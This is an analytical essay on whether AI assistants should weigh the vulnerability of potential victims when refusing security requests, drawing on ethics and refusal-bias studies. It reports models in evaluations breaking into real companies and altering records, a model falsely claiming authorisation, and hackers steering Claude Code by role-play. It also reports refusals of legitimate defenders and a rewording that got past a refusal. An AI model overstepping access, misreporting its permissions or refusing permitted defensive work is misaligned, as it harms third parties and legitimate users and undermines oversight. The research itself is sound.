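The comparison has two weaknesses. First, Paris and Haley both had accidents, whereas an attack on the hospital would be a crime, and English courts are reluctant to make people pay for crimes that strangers commit. The expected-harm formula partly addresses this by including the chance that the user is malicious, but the cases don't help us estimate that chance. Second, a court can spend days hearing evidence about one trench, while an assistant gets a few lines of text from someone who may be lying.

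The pesticide margin is more helpful when information is missing. A developer could assume in advance that hospitals are weakly defended and relax that assumption only for reliable evidence, such as verified access, rather than the user's word. It would have very little data for choosing the size of the margin, because nobody has an equivalent for password scripts of the animal studies that toxicologists start from. A tenfold margin would change the answer in many borderline cases. With a refusal threshold of $1,000, an estimate of $200 for a request about a hospital would become $2,000, and the assistant would refuse even the hospital's own IT manager.

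## Is it fair to protect some victims more than others?

When an AI assistant refuses a request about a hospital, it usually leaves an honest user without help. If it would have answered the same question about a bank, that user can reasonably ask why. The bank can complain too, because the assistant protects bank customers slightly less than hospital patients.

### Equal worth and equal answers

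A large bank employs cleaners and holds the savings of people who have very little. If thieves empty a cleaner's account, the bank's wealth is no comfort to the cleaner. An assistant that answers questions about banks but refuses them about charities seems to treat the cleaner's loss as less important than the same loss to someone the charity serves, and developers have no obvious right to rank people that way.

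This criticism is fair for some rules, but not for one based on expected harm. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, distinguished treating people as equals from treating them identically. His example was a parent with one dose of a drug and two sick children, one dying and the other uncomfortable. Tossing a coin would give the children identical chances without showing equal concern for them. Similarly, an assistant can refuse the hospital request because the script would do five times as much damage there, and still count each dollar of damage the same, whoever loses it.

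The objection is much stronger when two requests carry the same expected harm. In the earlier example where both came to $800, equal concern for the victims seems to require giving both requests the same answer. A developer who wants to refuse only the hospital request has to explain why the same harm counts for more there. The developer could argue that the two harms are equal in dollars but differ in other ways.

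### What a dollar of loss measures

Suppose a fraudster takes $50,000 from a retired executive with $2 million, and $20,000 from a pensioner who has nothing else. The executive loses two and a half times as much money, but few people would say the executive suffers more. An assistant that measured harm in dollars would be more careful about the scam on the executive, even if nobody had meant it to favour the rich.

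An extra dollar does less for people the more they already have, which economists call the diminishing marginal utility of income. Acland (2025), in *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, explains how this biases the analyses governments use to compare a policy's costs and benefits in money, because the same effect on someone's life counts for fewer dollars if the person is poor. For example, a rich family might pay $1,000 to avoid a week without heating, and a poor family only $100, though both would be equally cold.

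Income weights correct for this by counting each dollar for more or less depending on who gains or loses it. OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023), in which the White House Office of Management and Budget told American agencies how to analyse regulations, included this formula:

weight = (national median income ÷ median income of the affected group)^1.4

The exponent, 1.4, describes how fast the value of a dollar falls as income rises. For people on half the median income, the fraction in brackets is 2, and 2 to the power of 1.4 is about 2.64, so a dollar they lose counts as about $2.64. For people on twice the median income, a lost dollar counts as about 38 cents. The same loss therefore counts about seven times as much for the poorer group.

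Economists disagree about the exponent. Acland cites a range of 1.2 to 2.0, from studies of decisions such as insurance and saving, and uses the midpoint of 1.6. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's guide to appraising policies, uses 1.3. But HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, which covers valuing benefits to future and probably richer people, assumes 1.0.

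| Exponent | Who uses it | $1 lost at half the median income counts as | $1 lost at twice the median income counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | HM Treasury, for future benefits | $2.00 | $0.50 |
| 1.3 | HM Treasury, for rich and poor households | $2.46 | $0.41 |
| 1.4 | OMB, 2023 | $2.64 | $0.38 |
| 1.6 | Acland | $3.03 | $0.33 |

The choice of exponent matters more for the very poor. If someone has a tenth of the median income, each dollar they lose counts as $10 with an exponent of 1.0, $25 with 1.4 and $100 with 2.0. Acland warns that losses to a few very poor people could then outweigh everything else in an analysis, a problem known as the "tyranny of the poor". To prevent this, Acland limits the weights to between 0.2 and 5, but admits these limits are arbitrary.

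The formula gives the value of gaining or losing one dollar. It understates the harm of a loss that leaves the victim much poorer, because each dollar lost makes the next harder to spare. Any weight based on previous income is therefore too low for the pensioner who lost everything.

Organisations have no standard of living, so anyone weighting an organisation's loss has to work out which people bear it. If a food charity loses $20,000 and its clients, who have half the median income, go without $20,000 worth of food, the weighted loss is about $52,800. If a bank loses $20,000 and the cost falls on shareholders with twice the median income, the weighted loss is about $7,600. But if donors replaced the charity's money within a week, the right weight would depend on the donors' incomes. A charity's clients may also be well off, for example if it runs an opera house.

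Income weights matter less when people may die. American agencies put the same value on preventing a death whatever the person's income, and under the 2023 circular, they were not to add an income weight to that value. The strongest reason for caution about hospitals is that patients may die, which applies whether or not the patients are poor.

These weights belong in the estimate of expected harm, because they are meant to measure how badly a loss hurts. A developer could use them and still apply one threshold to everyone.

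### What happened to the American weights

OMB issued the final circular in November 2023, and it applied to proposed rules from March 2024. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that agencies that used weights also had to publish unweighted estimates. In 2024 Acland worked on a weighted analysis for the Food and Drug Administration, the first of its kind to appear in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

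Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, told OMB to revoke the circular and bring back the version from 2003. OMB did so in February, less than a year after the new one had taken effect. The 2003 version encourages agencies to analyse who gains and who loses but doesn't mention weights, according to Cecot, Hahn and Imamoglu (2026), in *How Well Do Governments Assess the Distributional Impacts of Policy?*

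The administration has since cut back cost-benefit analysis more generally. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) describes an October 2025 White House memo that shortened the review of deregulatory actions from 90 days to 28, and to 14 for repeals of rules considered unlawful. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency limited emissions from gas turbines without putting a dollar value on the health benefits. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026) calls this a substantial departure from 30 years of practice.

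Britain still recommends income weights, but officials rarely use them. Cecot and colleagues found them in only 5 of 489 British analyses from 2016 to 2020, mostly of policies that moved income between rich and poor. They found none in the American or EU analyses. A developer that adopted these weights would therefore be doing something governments seldom do.

The American dispute is mainly about whether regulators should act on the fact that a dollar matters more to a pensioner than to a millionaire, so the reversal isn't evidence against that fact. Every past president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis opposed the weights when OMB proposed them. Some critics argue that it is wasteful to spend $2 protecting $1 of a poor person's property when the government could give that person money. This argument is weaker against an AI developer, which can't compensate a stranger it will never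 identify. Other critics doubt that the weights reflect what society wants, and an AI company has even less right than an elected government to decide that.

### Priority for people who are worse off

Now suppose a developer could measure harm in well-being instead of dollars. Two attacks would each reduce one person's well-being by the same amount, but one victim is comfortable and the other is already struggling. Is there still a reason to worry more about the attack on the struggling person?

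The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1991) argued in *Equality or priority* that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, which he called the Priority View. He begins with an example from Thomas Nagel, in which a parent has one healthy child and one with a painful condition, and must choose where to live. Moving to the suburbs would benefit the healthy child, while moving to the city would get the other child treatment. Even if the healthy child would gain more from the suburbs, many people think the parent should choose the city.

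The Priority View differs from the economists' weights, which rest on the diminishing utility of money. It rests on the diminishing moral importance of utility itself, as Parfit put it in an unpublished manuscript. Someone who accepts both ideas would apply an income weight to convert a poor person's loss from dollars into well-being, then a priority weight to count that loss of well-being for more. Economists can estimate the income weight from behaviour, but the Priority View alone doesn't determine the size of the priority weight.

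The Priority View avoids a problem for people who think inequality is bad in itself. An assistant could make a bank and a hospital more equally secure by helping criminals break into the bank. Only the criminals would benefit, but someone who values equality for its own sake would have to call the result better in one respect. On the Priority View, weakening the bank is not good in any respect. Parfit calls this problem for egalitarians the Levelling Down Objection. Some egalitarians reply that the result is still worse overall, but Parfit (2012) argues that a theory can also be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

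The Priority View has critics too. Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve imagine someone who will soon develop either a mild or a severe disability, with equal chances, and must choose one of two drugs now. One drug helps only if the disability is mild and the other only if it is severe, and both offer the same expected gain in well-being. It seems reasonable for the patient, or a doctor acting on the patient's behalf, to be indifferent between them. But the Priority View favours the drug for the severe disability, even though no other person's interests could justify the preference. This matters for AI assistants because they always deal with risks and often have only one possible victim to consider.

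McCarthy's *The Priority View* defends the view's central principle but concludes that the view itself fails. Developers would also have a practical problem, because nobody can measure well-being precisely enough to separate how much a loss hurts from how much that hurt should count. If a developer multiplied charities' losses by 1.5, one employee could justify it as an income weight and another as a priority weight. A third might then think one of those weights was missing and add it, and the developer would be counting the same disadvantage twice.

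### What people owe to strangers who depend on them

In *Protecting the Vulnerable*, Robert Goodin (1985) argues that most people are wrong to put family, friends and colleagues first and leave strangers whatever remains, because our choices can harm many people to whom we have promised nothing. *The Vulnerability Principle*, a commentary on the book, explains that, for Goodin, we have special responsibilities to protect others to the extent that they are especially vulnerable to our choices or depend on them. These responsibilities come from that dependence rather than from how badly off someone is. Unlike the user, the rural hospital has no agreement with the AI company, so it is a good example of a stranger who has been promised nothing.

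*Vulnerability vs. Voluntarism* describes the main alternative, which is that special responsibilities come from commitments people choose to make, such as promises and contracts. On this view, the developer owes its users what it agreed to provide, and owes the hospital only what everybody owes a stranger. Goodin's best counterexample is children. A baby has no contract with anyone but still needs somebody to look after it. In a passage quoted in *Parental Responsibility*, he accepts that society assigns this job, usually to the parents, but argues that the responsibility itself comes from the child's vulnerability.

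Goodin's principle seems to cover too much. A bakery is vulnerable to a better one opening next door, but the new baker has no duty to protect it. *Why bioethics needs a concept* similarly points out that everybody is vulnerable in some way, since we all have bodies and depend on other people. Ethicists therefore need a worked-out account of vulnerability before they can use it to justify protecting anyone in particular. The baby example also shows that somebody has to assign the responsibility, and a hospital's board, its software suppliers and the police are more obvious choices than a chatbot.

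Even so, Goodin's argument helps explain which kind of vulnerability should matter to an assistant. However exposed the hospital is to criminals in general, it is vulnerable to the assistant's choices only to the extent that the assistant's help would add to what criminals can already do. So Goodin's principle supports counting expected harm to strangers, but it gives little reason to give an equal harm more weight because the stranger is poor.

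### Organisations that did not pay for security

A rule based on expected harm may seem unfair to organisations that spend heavily on security. In the original example, the script carried an expected harm of $2,500 at the hospital, so the assistant refused. Suppose the hospital adds a second check at login, which cuts the uplift from 0.05 to 0.01. The expected harm falls to $500, below the $1,000 threshold. The assistant will now help people attack the hospital's login page, but will still refuse to help them attack a neighbouring hospital that spent nothing on security.

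The hospital is still much safer than before, because the second check also works against the many attackers who don't use this assistant. Its staff can now get help with testing too. A lifeguard who mostly watches the children who can't swim isn't being unfair to the parents who paid for swimming lessons. Few organisations seem likely to leave their systems open in the hope that a chatbot would turn attackers away.

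Some weakly defended organisations deserve blame. UnitedHealth could have afforded to protect Change Healthcare's login page properly, whereas a rural hospital with a 2% profit margin may be unable to afford staff to watch its network at night. But if an assistant were less careful about harm to Change because UnitedHealth was to blame, much of that harm would fall on clinics and patients who had no say in Change's security.

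A victim's blame for its own loss is more relevant to whether that loss should get extra weight. A developer that gives extra weight to losses by badly off victims might reasonably not do so for a profitable furniture maker that ignored years of warnings and has few people depending on it. The furniture maker's loss would still count in full in the estimate, just as a break-in is still burglary if the owner left a window open.

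### Layers instead of labels

Special rules for "vulnerable groups" can be insulting and inaccurate. A 75-year-old retired fraud investigator probably needs less protection from scams than a 35-year-old whose partner has just died. Old and disabled people already deal with others who assume they can't cope. An assistant that made the same assumption in millions of conversations could spread it further.

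In *Rubens, Corsets and Taxonomies* (2015), the Argentine bioethicist Florencia Luna responds to three ethicists who had proposed sorting vulnerability into types. She treats vulnerability as layers that depend on a person's situation rather than as a label for a group. For example, being a woman doesn't in itself make someone vulnerable. A woman in a country that denies reproductive rights has one layer of vulnerability, and if she is also poor, she has another. Education or money may help her overcome some of the effects, and a layer can disappear when her circumstances change.

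The rural hospital's layers of vulnerability might be its old software, its unmonitored network and the hour's drive to the next emergency department. The hospital can fix the software and pay someone to monitor the network, but its patients would still live an hour from another emergency department. An assistant that followed Luna's approach would give weight to facts like these and very little to the word "rural".

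Often the assistant knows only that the target is a hospital. It can then reasonably start from what is true of hospitals on average, as an insurer does with a new customer, as long as it revises the estimate when it learns more. If it could never learn more, it would in effect be judging the hospital by its label, and the objection that this is stereotyping would be hard to answer.

### The users who get refused

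Many of the people who ask about charities' networks or scams that target pensioners work with those groups, so extra caution mostly affects them. In the original example, 990 of the 1,000 people who asked about the hospital were honest. Refusing all 1,000 would deny help to the ten malicious users, but also to 990 honest people who are less likely than a bank's staff to have a consultant they can call instead. Models already refuse unevenly, which makes it harder for these users to trust that a refusal has a good reason.

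A fair rule has to count what these users lose. The $1,000 threshold reflects the benefit of an answer, so if a password test is worth $3,000 to the hospital, the threshold for that request should be $3,000. The assistant should answer, because the expected harm of $2,500 is below that threshold.

The same reasoning limits the effect of an extra weight. In the $800 case, a weight of 1.5 raised the hospital's figure to $1,200, so the assistant refused. But if most of the requests come from the hospital's own staff, most of the $1,000 of good also goes to the hospital. Applying the same weight to that good raises it to $1,500, so the assistant should answer. Acland applies income weights to benefits as well as costs for a similar reason. A weight favours refusal only when the people who gain from the answer are better off than the people the answer puts at risk, as when a security company wants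 the script for a sales demonstration.

Users also need to be able to predict what an AI will help with. A consultant who tests charities' networks can't plan a week's work if each answer depends on a hidden estimate of how much the charity would lose. Users will also find it hard to challenge a refusal if they don't know the reason for it. A published list of specially protected organisations would be easier to follow, but it would bring back the problem of labels, and attackers would learn which words to leave out of their requests.

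The law often works without such lists. Drivers must take reasonable care, which nobody can define exactly, and they learn what it means from rules and examples. A developer could likewise publish the relevant factors with worked cases, and tell refused users what evidence would change the answer. If it used an extra weight, it could follow HM Treasury, which requires analysts to show weighted and unweighted estimates together. Reviewers could then find the requests the assistant refused only because of the weight.

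### Which objections apply to which use of vulnerability

The objections about equal worth and responsibility count only against giving extra weight to harms because the victims are vulnerable. Neither is a reason to ignore that an attack would do more damage at one organisation than at another. But a developer that counted equal harms unequally would have to justify that to the bank's cleaner. It would need something like the Priority View, which many philosophers reject, and it would also have to apply the extra weight to the benefits of an answer.

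The objections about stereotyping, refused users and predictability could be strong enough to rule out any use of vulnerability, even in the estimate. If an assistant can rarely learn more about a victim than a label, or if its caution mostly leads it to refuse the people who protect the hospital, it may do better to use the same average estimate for every target. How serious these objections are depends on how accurately assistants can identify likely victims and which users they refuse.

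## Can an assistant tell who would be harmed?

An assistant's evidence about the victim varies a lot between tasks. An assistant that runs commands itself, called an agent, may see the target's files and computer names. In an ordinary chat, an assistant has only what the user writes, which may not include the target's name. Sometimes it has no evidence because the user wants a general-purpose tool that would work against anyone.

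### How far to trust each kind of evidence

| Evidence, from most to least reliable | What it can show about the victim | How easily a malicious user can fake it or leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| Files and computer names that an agent sees | Often a lot, including old software and missing backups | Hard to fake, though the user can show the agent only part of the job |
| A target named in the request | The type of organisation, and sometimes its size and location | Easy to leave out, unless the task depends on it |
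| The user's own account of the job | Whatever the user chooses to mention | Very easy to fake |
| Nothing, as with a general-purpose tool | Only who tends to get hurt on average | There is nothing to fake |

The best evidence of who would be harmed is what an agent sees, because an attacker needs the agent to work on the real network. If the network map that the firewall attacker gave an AI service had come from a hospital, computer names such as "pharmacy" or "x-ray" would probably have revealed that.

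An agent tends to get this evidence late, though, because it is usually already inside the network by the time it can read the names of a hospital's internal computers. It also learns more about how easy the hospital is to harm than about how much patients would lose. The servers don't show, for example, that the next emergency department is an hour's drive away, although the agent could look that up once it knew the hospital's name.

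A user can easily leave out the target's name when the task doesn't depend on it. Someone who wants to break into a rural hospital can ask for a password script without mentioning the hospital, because the script would be the same. Hiding the victim is harder in some frauds. For example, an email that pretends to come from a particular charity's treasurer has to name the charity.

Users' descriptions of themselves are the easiest to fake. CircleID reports that the hackers who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against 30 organisations in September 2025 told it to act as a cybersecurity employee. But an assistant that disbelieves everyone can end up refusing honest users. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude Code turning down a user who claimed to be a Wikipedia security engineer and wanted to test a login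 page. Whether the refusal was right depended on whether the user was telling the truth, which the model had no way to check. Asking for documents wouldn't have helped much, since anyone can forge them. That is partly why Linder and colleagues would judge the technical content of a request instead.

When a user requests a general-purpose tool, as in the Haley case, the assistant can only estimate how often password scripts are used against clinics. That estimate is the same for every user who asks for such a script, so it can't justify answering them differently.

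### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose an assistant receives 100,000 security requests, and 1,000 of them are part of an attempt to harm a vulnerable organisation. A detector catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 99,000. These figures are invented, but a 5% false-positive rate would be respectable for a judgement based on a few lines of text.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
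|---|---|---|---|
| Would harm a vulnerable organisation | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Would not | 4,950 | 94,050 | 99,000 |
| Total | 5,850 | 94,150 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags are right, or about 15%. The detector is fairly accurate, but there are 99 harmless requests for every harmful one, so even a small error rate produces many false alarms.

Catching more attackers would barely change the share of flags that are correct. If the detector caught all 1,000, that share would be about 17%. Cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% instead would raise it to 48%.

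To cut false alarms, the assistant needs evidence that separates attackers from defenders, which the target's name doesn't provide. Suppose 20,000 of the 100,000 requests concern vulnerable organisations, and 1,000 of those are malicious. An assistant that identified all 20,000 still wouldn't know which 5% were malicious. The rest might come from the organisations' own staff and consultants.

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on. If all the vulnerable organisations were like the rural hospital in the first example, the average request would again have an expected harm of $2,500. That is over the $1,000 threshold, so an assistant without a detector would refuse all 100,000 requests. With the detector, a flagged request would have an expected harm of about $38,000 and an unflagged one about $270, so the assistant could answer the unflagged requests, which make up 94% of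 the total.

A 15% chance of harm can justify a refusal or a follow-up question, but not closing the account or otherwise treating the user as a criminal, because more than five out of six flagged users have done nothing wrong.

The result also depends heavily on how common harmful requests are, which a developer can only guess because attackers don't disclose what they did. If only 100 of the 100,000 requests were harmful, fewer than 2% of the same detector's flags would be correct.

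### Agents often ignore what they see

Better evidence helps only if the model uses it. Jones and colleagues tested this by asking eight models, working as agents, to look for security flaws in government, healthcare, power and transport websites.

In one experiment, the researchers put crude dummy pages at the addresses of real websites. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex always refused to test the pages, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite refused 99% of the time. The pages were plainly demonstrations, and the models apparently refused because of the addresses.

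In a harder test, the agents saw real websites to which the researchers had added flawed pages. Six of the eight models now refused at most 5% of the time. A model identified the target as real and refused in only 18 of 800 runs.

The researchers also let the models take a first look at a site and then asked whether it was real. When the request gave the site's true address, the models answered correctly between 25% and 98% of the time, depending on the model. When it gave an uninformative address for the same kind of site, they were right at most 15% of the time. Their answers therefore depended mainly on the address, which the user supplies, even though the models could have examined the pages.

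Recognising a real target didn't always make the models cautious either. When asked only to plan a security test of a live website, most models could tell that the site was real, but six of the eight never refused. This is partly defensible, because a plan does less harm than an attack. But when the researchers asked the models to explain themselves, in 69% of the explanations they cited a defensive purpose that the request hadn't mentioned. Those explanations may not give the models' true reasons, and these models are older than the current ones. Even so, an assistant that assumes an innocent purpose the user never gave is unlikely to protect anybody.

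### Tests that reached real companies

More serious failures came to light in 2026, when developers found that models in security tests had entered real companies' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases at Anthropic, which disclosed a fourth in September. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise. They told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

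In an exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 made no progress against its fictional target, so it found a real company with almost the same name online and broke into that instead. It did this in four runs, and in at least one it downloaded and altered real users' records. According to Anthropic's September assessment, the model correctly noted that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise, because the names matched and it could reach the site from the exercise network.

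Anthropic then reran parts of this attack with small changes to what the model saw. The model acted against the company in 67% of reruns when it saw a record showing that the business had existed for years, and in 69% without the record. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Signs that the model lacked permission therefore affected its behaviour much more than evidence that the victim was real.

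Opus 4.7 was also more likely to admit that it lacked permission when asked directly. It raised the issue unprompted in only 1.5% of reruns. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorisation, and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that it didn't have permission.

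Claude Mythos 5 discounted much more evidence, and ended up in the live database of a security company that had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic later showed each piece of computer output from that run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the rest were real.

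Adding stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that it might be. At one point in the run, it did so in about 11% of reruns without the added signs and 88% with them. Its actions hardly changed. It gave up its planned attack only when Anthropic added an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to continue.

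An unreleased research model stopped after it recognised a real company's name, but that may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, and never when the researchers replaced the name with a fictional one.

In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to think everything was simulated. By September, it had concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

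Meta had a similar incident, which Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) also attributes to a configuration error. Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like those in the earlier cases. OpenAI's agent, by contrast, broke out onto the internet by itself. In a separate British government test, the researchers had deliberately given the models internet access. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the researchers weren't sure how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

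Anthropic's four incidents involved only seven runs, and its first search covered about 141,000 runs. The models had been told to attack something and lacked the cyber safeguards that released versions have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, its newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, took seriously harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5.

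Still, it is easier to tell whether a company is real than how vulnerable it is, and these models often got the easier question wrong after a misleading prompt. A malicious user can also claim that a target is fictional.

Mistakes like these may also mostly harm vulnerable organisations. In the first three cases, basic methods were enough to get in, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed the intrusions. An agent that keeps trying systems until it gets into one will tend to end up in poorly defended organisations, even if it never considers who they are.

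### Which victims do models protect now?

A model that misjudges individual targets might still refuse more often, on average, when the victim is vulnerable. The most direct tests of this use hateful text about groups of people, not cyberattacks. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, used 800 malicious requests with a blank for the group, such as a request for an essay on why a group shouldn't get important jobs. They filled each blank with each of 41 groups, which made 32,800 prompts, so any consistent difference in refusals must come from the group.

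The tests covered GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. Among nationalities, the models refused most consistently when the target was Mexican and least often when the target was American, Canadian or French. They refused more often when the target was transgender than when it was another man or woman, and more often for Jews and Muslims than for other religious groups. Of the ten religions, Taoists got the fewest refusals. The only exception to these patterns was GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference by gender.

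This pattern matches vulnerability only loosely. Transgender people face more hostility than most, but Taoists are a tiny minority in most English-speaking countries and got less protection than Christians. Khorramrouz and Levy treat all such differences as bias. On an expected-harm view, some could be justified if the same text harmed one group more than another, but the results give no evidence that the models were estimating harm.

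In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open models, whose parameters anyone can download. They concluded that the models protect disabled people much less well than racial and religious groups. They suggest this may be because safety training concentrates on the groups that get the most public attention. If so, models would neglect victims who get little attention.

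Their own figures give this conclusion little support. The gap is clear in only one model, a small Indian one called Airavata, which produced harmful text for 9% of prompts about people with mental disabilities and roughly 3% to 6% of those about other groups. In most other models, the rate for disabled people was close to zero or no higher than for other groups. For example, DeepSeek-R1-7B's rate was 0.05% for people with mental disabilities and 0.59% for Jewish people.

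The two AI judges that graded the answers also disagreed about what counted as harmful. One put Llama-3.1-8B's overall rate at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%, a bigger difference than most of the gaps between groups.

The judges agreed much more on refusals of harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 12% of those about Latinos. An older Llama model refused a user who wrote about being proud of their Jewish heritage. An assistant that is extra cautious about a group can therefore deny help to members of that group, much as one that is extra cautious about hospitals can deny help to hospital staff.

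It is also hard to tell why a model refuses. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026) reports uneven refusals in one small Llama model, but notes that prompts about North Koreans may trigger refusals because of sanctions rather than nationality bias.

How often some models refuse also depends on who is targeting whom. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) reports that DeepSeek was 12.5 points more likely to refuse a joke about blind people when the prompt described the speaker as able-bodied than when it didn't mention the speaker. When the speaker was blind, models became more permissive about jokes on other groups too. The researchers object that this treats some people as inherently weak, which is a version of the complaint about labels.

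### Do refusals rise with the size of the harm?

In at least one area, models can respond to how many people would be affected, which is closely related to the size of the loss. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) gave 24 models requests for help with gaining power at someone else's expense, for example by taking over another person's position. The models refused 13.8% of the requests when an individual would lose power and 41.3% when a whole society would. Comparison requests that shifted nobody's power showed no such trend.

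The requests differed in the target's scale and nationality but not in how well the target could defend itself. Models protected American targets slightly less than others, as they did in Khorramrouz and Levy's tests. They may be treating Americans as better able to look after themselves, but neither study tested that explanation.

In biology, refusals track danger much less consistently. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 47 sets of three research requests. Each set asks for the same kind of help with proteins from three risk categories, ranging from ordinary human proteins to toxins and proteins from dangerous microbes. Across 19 models, the overall refusal rate ran from 0.1% to 94.6%. A model that refuses almost nothing or almost everything can't be distinguishing much between the categories.

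Grok 4.20's refusals tracked risk most closely, scoring 0.787 on a scale where 0 means refusals are unrelated to risk and 1 means they match it perfectly, though it ranked only seventh in how often it refused. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at catching the riskiest requests. Nearly all refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same reason code, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the models used standard templates rather than reasoning case by case.

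A model may encode how bad a harm is without using that information when it refuses. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) copied parts of the internal activity of OLMo-3, a small open model, from one request to another and measured what changed. The model's moral judgements drew on a broad range of moral information, but its refusals used little beyond a general signal that something was harmful. A model like this could rate a hospital blackout as far worse than a warehouse blackout and still refuse to help with both equally often. Llama's refusals drew on broader moral information, so this may not be true of most models.

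*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) reports that words such as "exploit" also made assistants more likely to refuse security requests, even when the user had stated that the work was authorised.

No published test appears to compare security requests that differ only in whether they name a hospital, a bank, a charity or a warehouse. Jones and colleagues came closest, but they tested only targets in sectors where they think models should always refuse. So we don't know whether current assistants would treat the user who named the bank differently from the one who named the rural hospital, or which of them would get more help.

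Researchers could easily run this experiment using Khorramrouz and Levy's method, writing several hundred security requests with a blank for the target and filling it with different organisations. Some versions should add facts that contradict what the label suggests, such as a hospital with excellent defences or a warehouse that supplies the only dialysis clinic for miles. If refusals depended on the word "hospital" and didn't change with those facts, a developer couldn't rely on the model to estimate how vulnerable a particular victim was.

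## Would stricter treatment help the organisations it is meant to protect?

A hospital's IT manager who asks an AI assistant for a password test has good reason to mention the hospital to explain the request, but a criminal can leave it out. If the assistant is more cautious when it sees the word "hospital", the people it refuses may therefore be mostly hospital staff.

In the original example, ten of the 1,000 people who asked about the rural hospital were malicious, and each request carried an expected harm of $2,500. Suppose the assistant starts refusing all these requests, and eight of the ten criminals learn to leave out the hospital's name and ask for a script that works on any login page. The assistant now refuses 990 honest users and two criminals. The expected harm of a request that names the hospital has fallen to about $500, below the $1,000 threshold, so the formula no longer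 supports refusing it.

Refusing honest users can also leave hospitals less secure. Even if all ten criminals had kept naming the hospital and a refusal had stopped them all, the rule would have prevented only $2.5 million of expected loss, or about $2,500 for each honest user it turned away. A password test is worth more than that if it lowers the chance of a $5 million break-in by more than about one in 2,000, and finding a single weak administrator's password could easily do so. This comparison assumes that refused users give up, but free password-testing tools exist, so some of the IT managers and some of the criminals would run the test anyway.

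### How often models refuse defenders

The most detailed figures on this come from *Defensive Refusal Bias*, by researchers at Scale AI, a company that supplies data and testing to AI developers. They collected 2,390 requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, an American contest in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. All were legitimate, but AI models refused 12.2% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

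The models refused most often when students asked for help with system hardening, which means changing a system's settings to make it harder to attack. They refused 43.8% of those requests, 34.3% of requests to analyse malicious software, 22.7% of requests to look for weaknesses, and no requests to help read system logs. A weakly defended hospital probably needs help with hardening more than it needs the other kinds of help.

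Wording made a large difference. The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained one of 11 words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the rest. They refused 21.8% of requests from students who mentioned that they had permission, for example by writing that they were on the "blue team" (the defenders), and 11.6% of the others.

When a request contained both an attack word and a claim of permission, the refusal rate was 50%. The study's other percentages imply that only about ten requests contained both, so this rate is a rough estimate.

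The researchers suggest that models treat a claim of permission as a sign that the task is dangerous, or have learned that attackers often make such claims. Students may also have mentioned permission mainly when they wanted something more aggressive. To test this, the researchers removed the claims and asked again, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. In one case, Llama refused to write a program that tried default passwords on every web application in a network, for a "cybersecurity competition try-out". It agreed when the request mentioned a "cybersecurity challenge" instead. The program was much like the script in the hospital example, and the rewording made it no safer.

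However, the paper describes rewriting requests that a model had already refused. Models often answer the same question differently on a second attempt, so some of those refusals might have disappeared without any rewording. The paper doesn't describe resubmitting the original text for comparison.

The refusal rates are probably too high as well. The researchers counted refusals with software that looked for phrases such as "I can't help". In a check of 200 answers, the software counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The researchers also used keywords to sort the requests by task, so a request counted as hardening only if it contained certain phrases, such as "harden" or "lock down".

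*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary by one of the researchers, adds that models were somewhat more willing to help when students described an attack in progress. This difference disappeared when the request contained words associated with attacks or a claim of permission. If models treat hospitals the same way, they may be more useful to them after a break-in than in preventing one.

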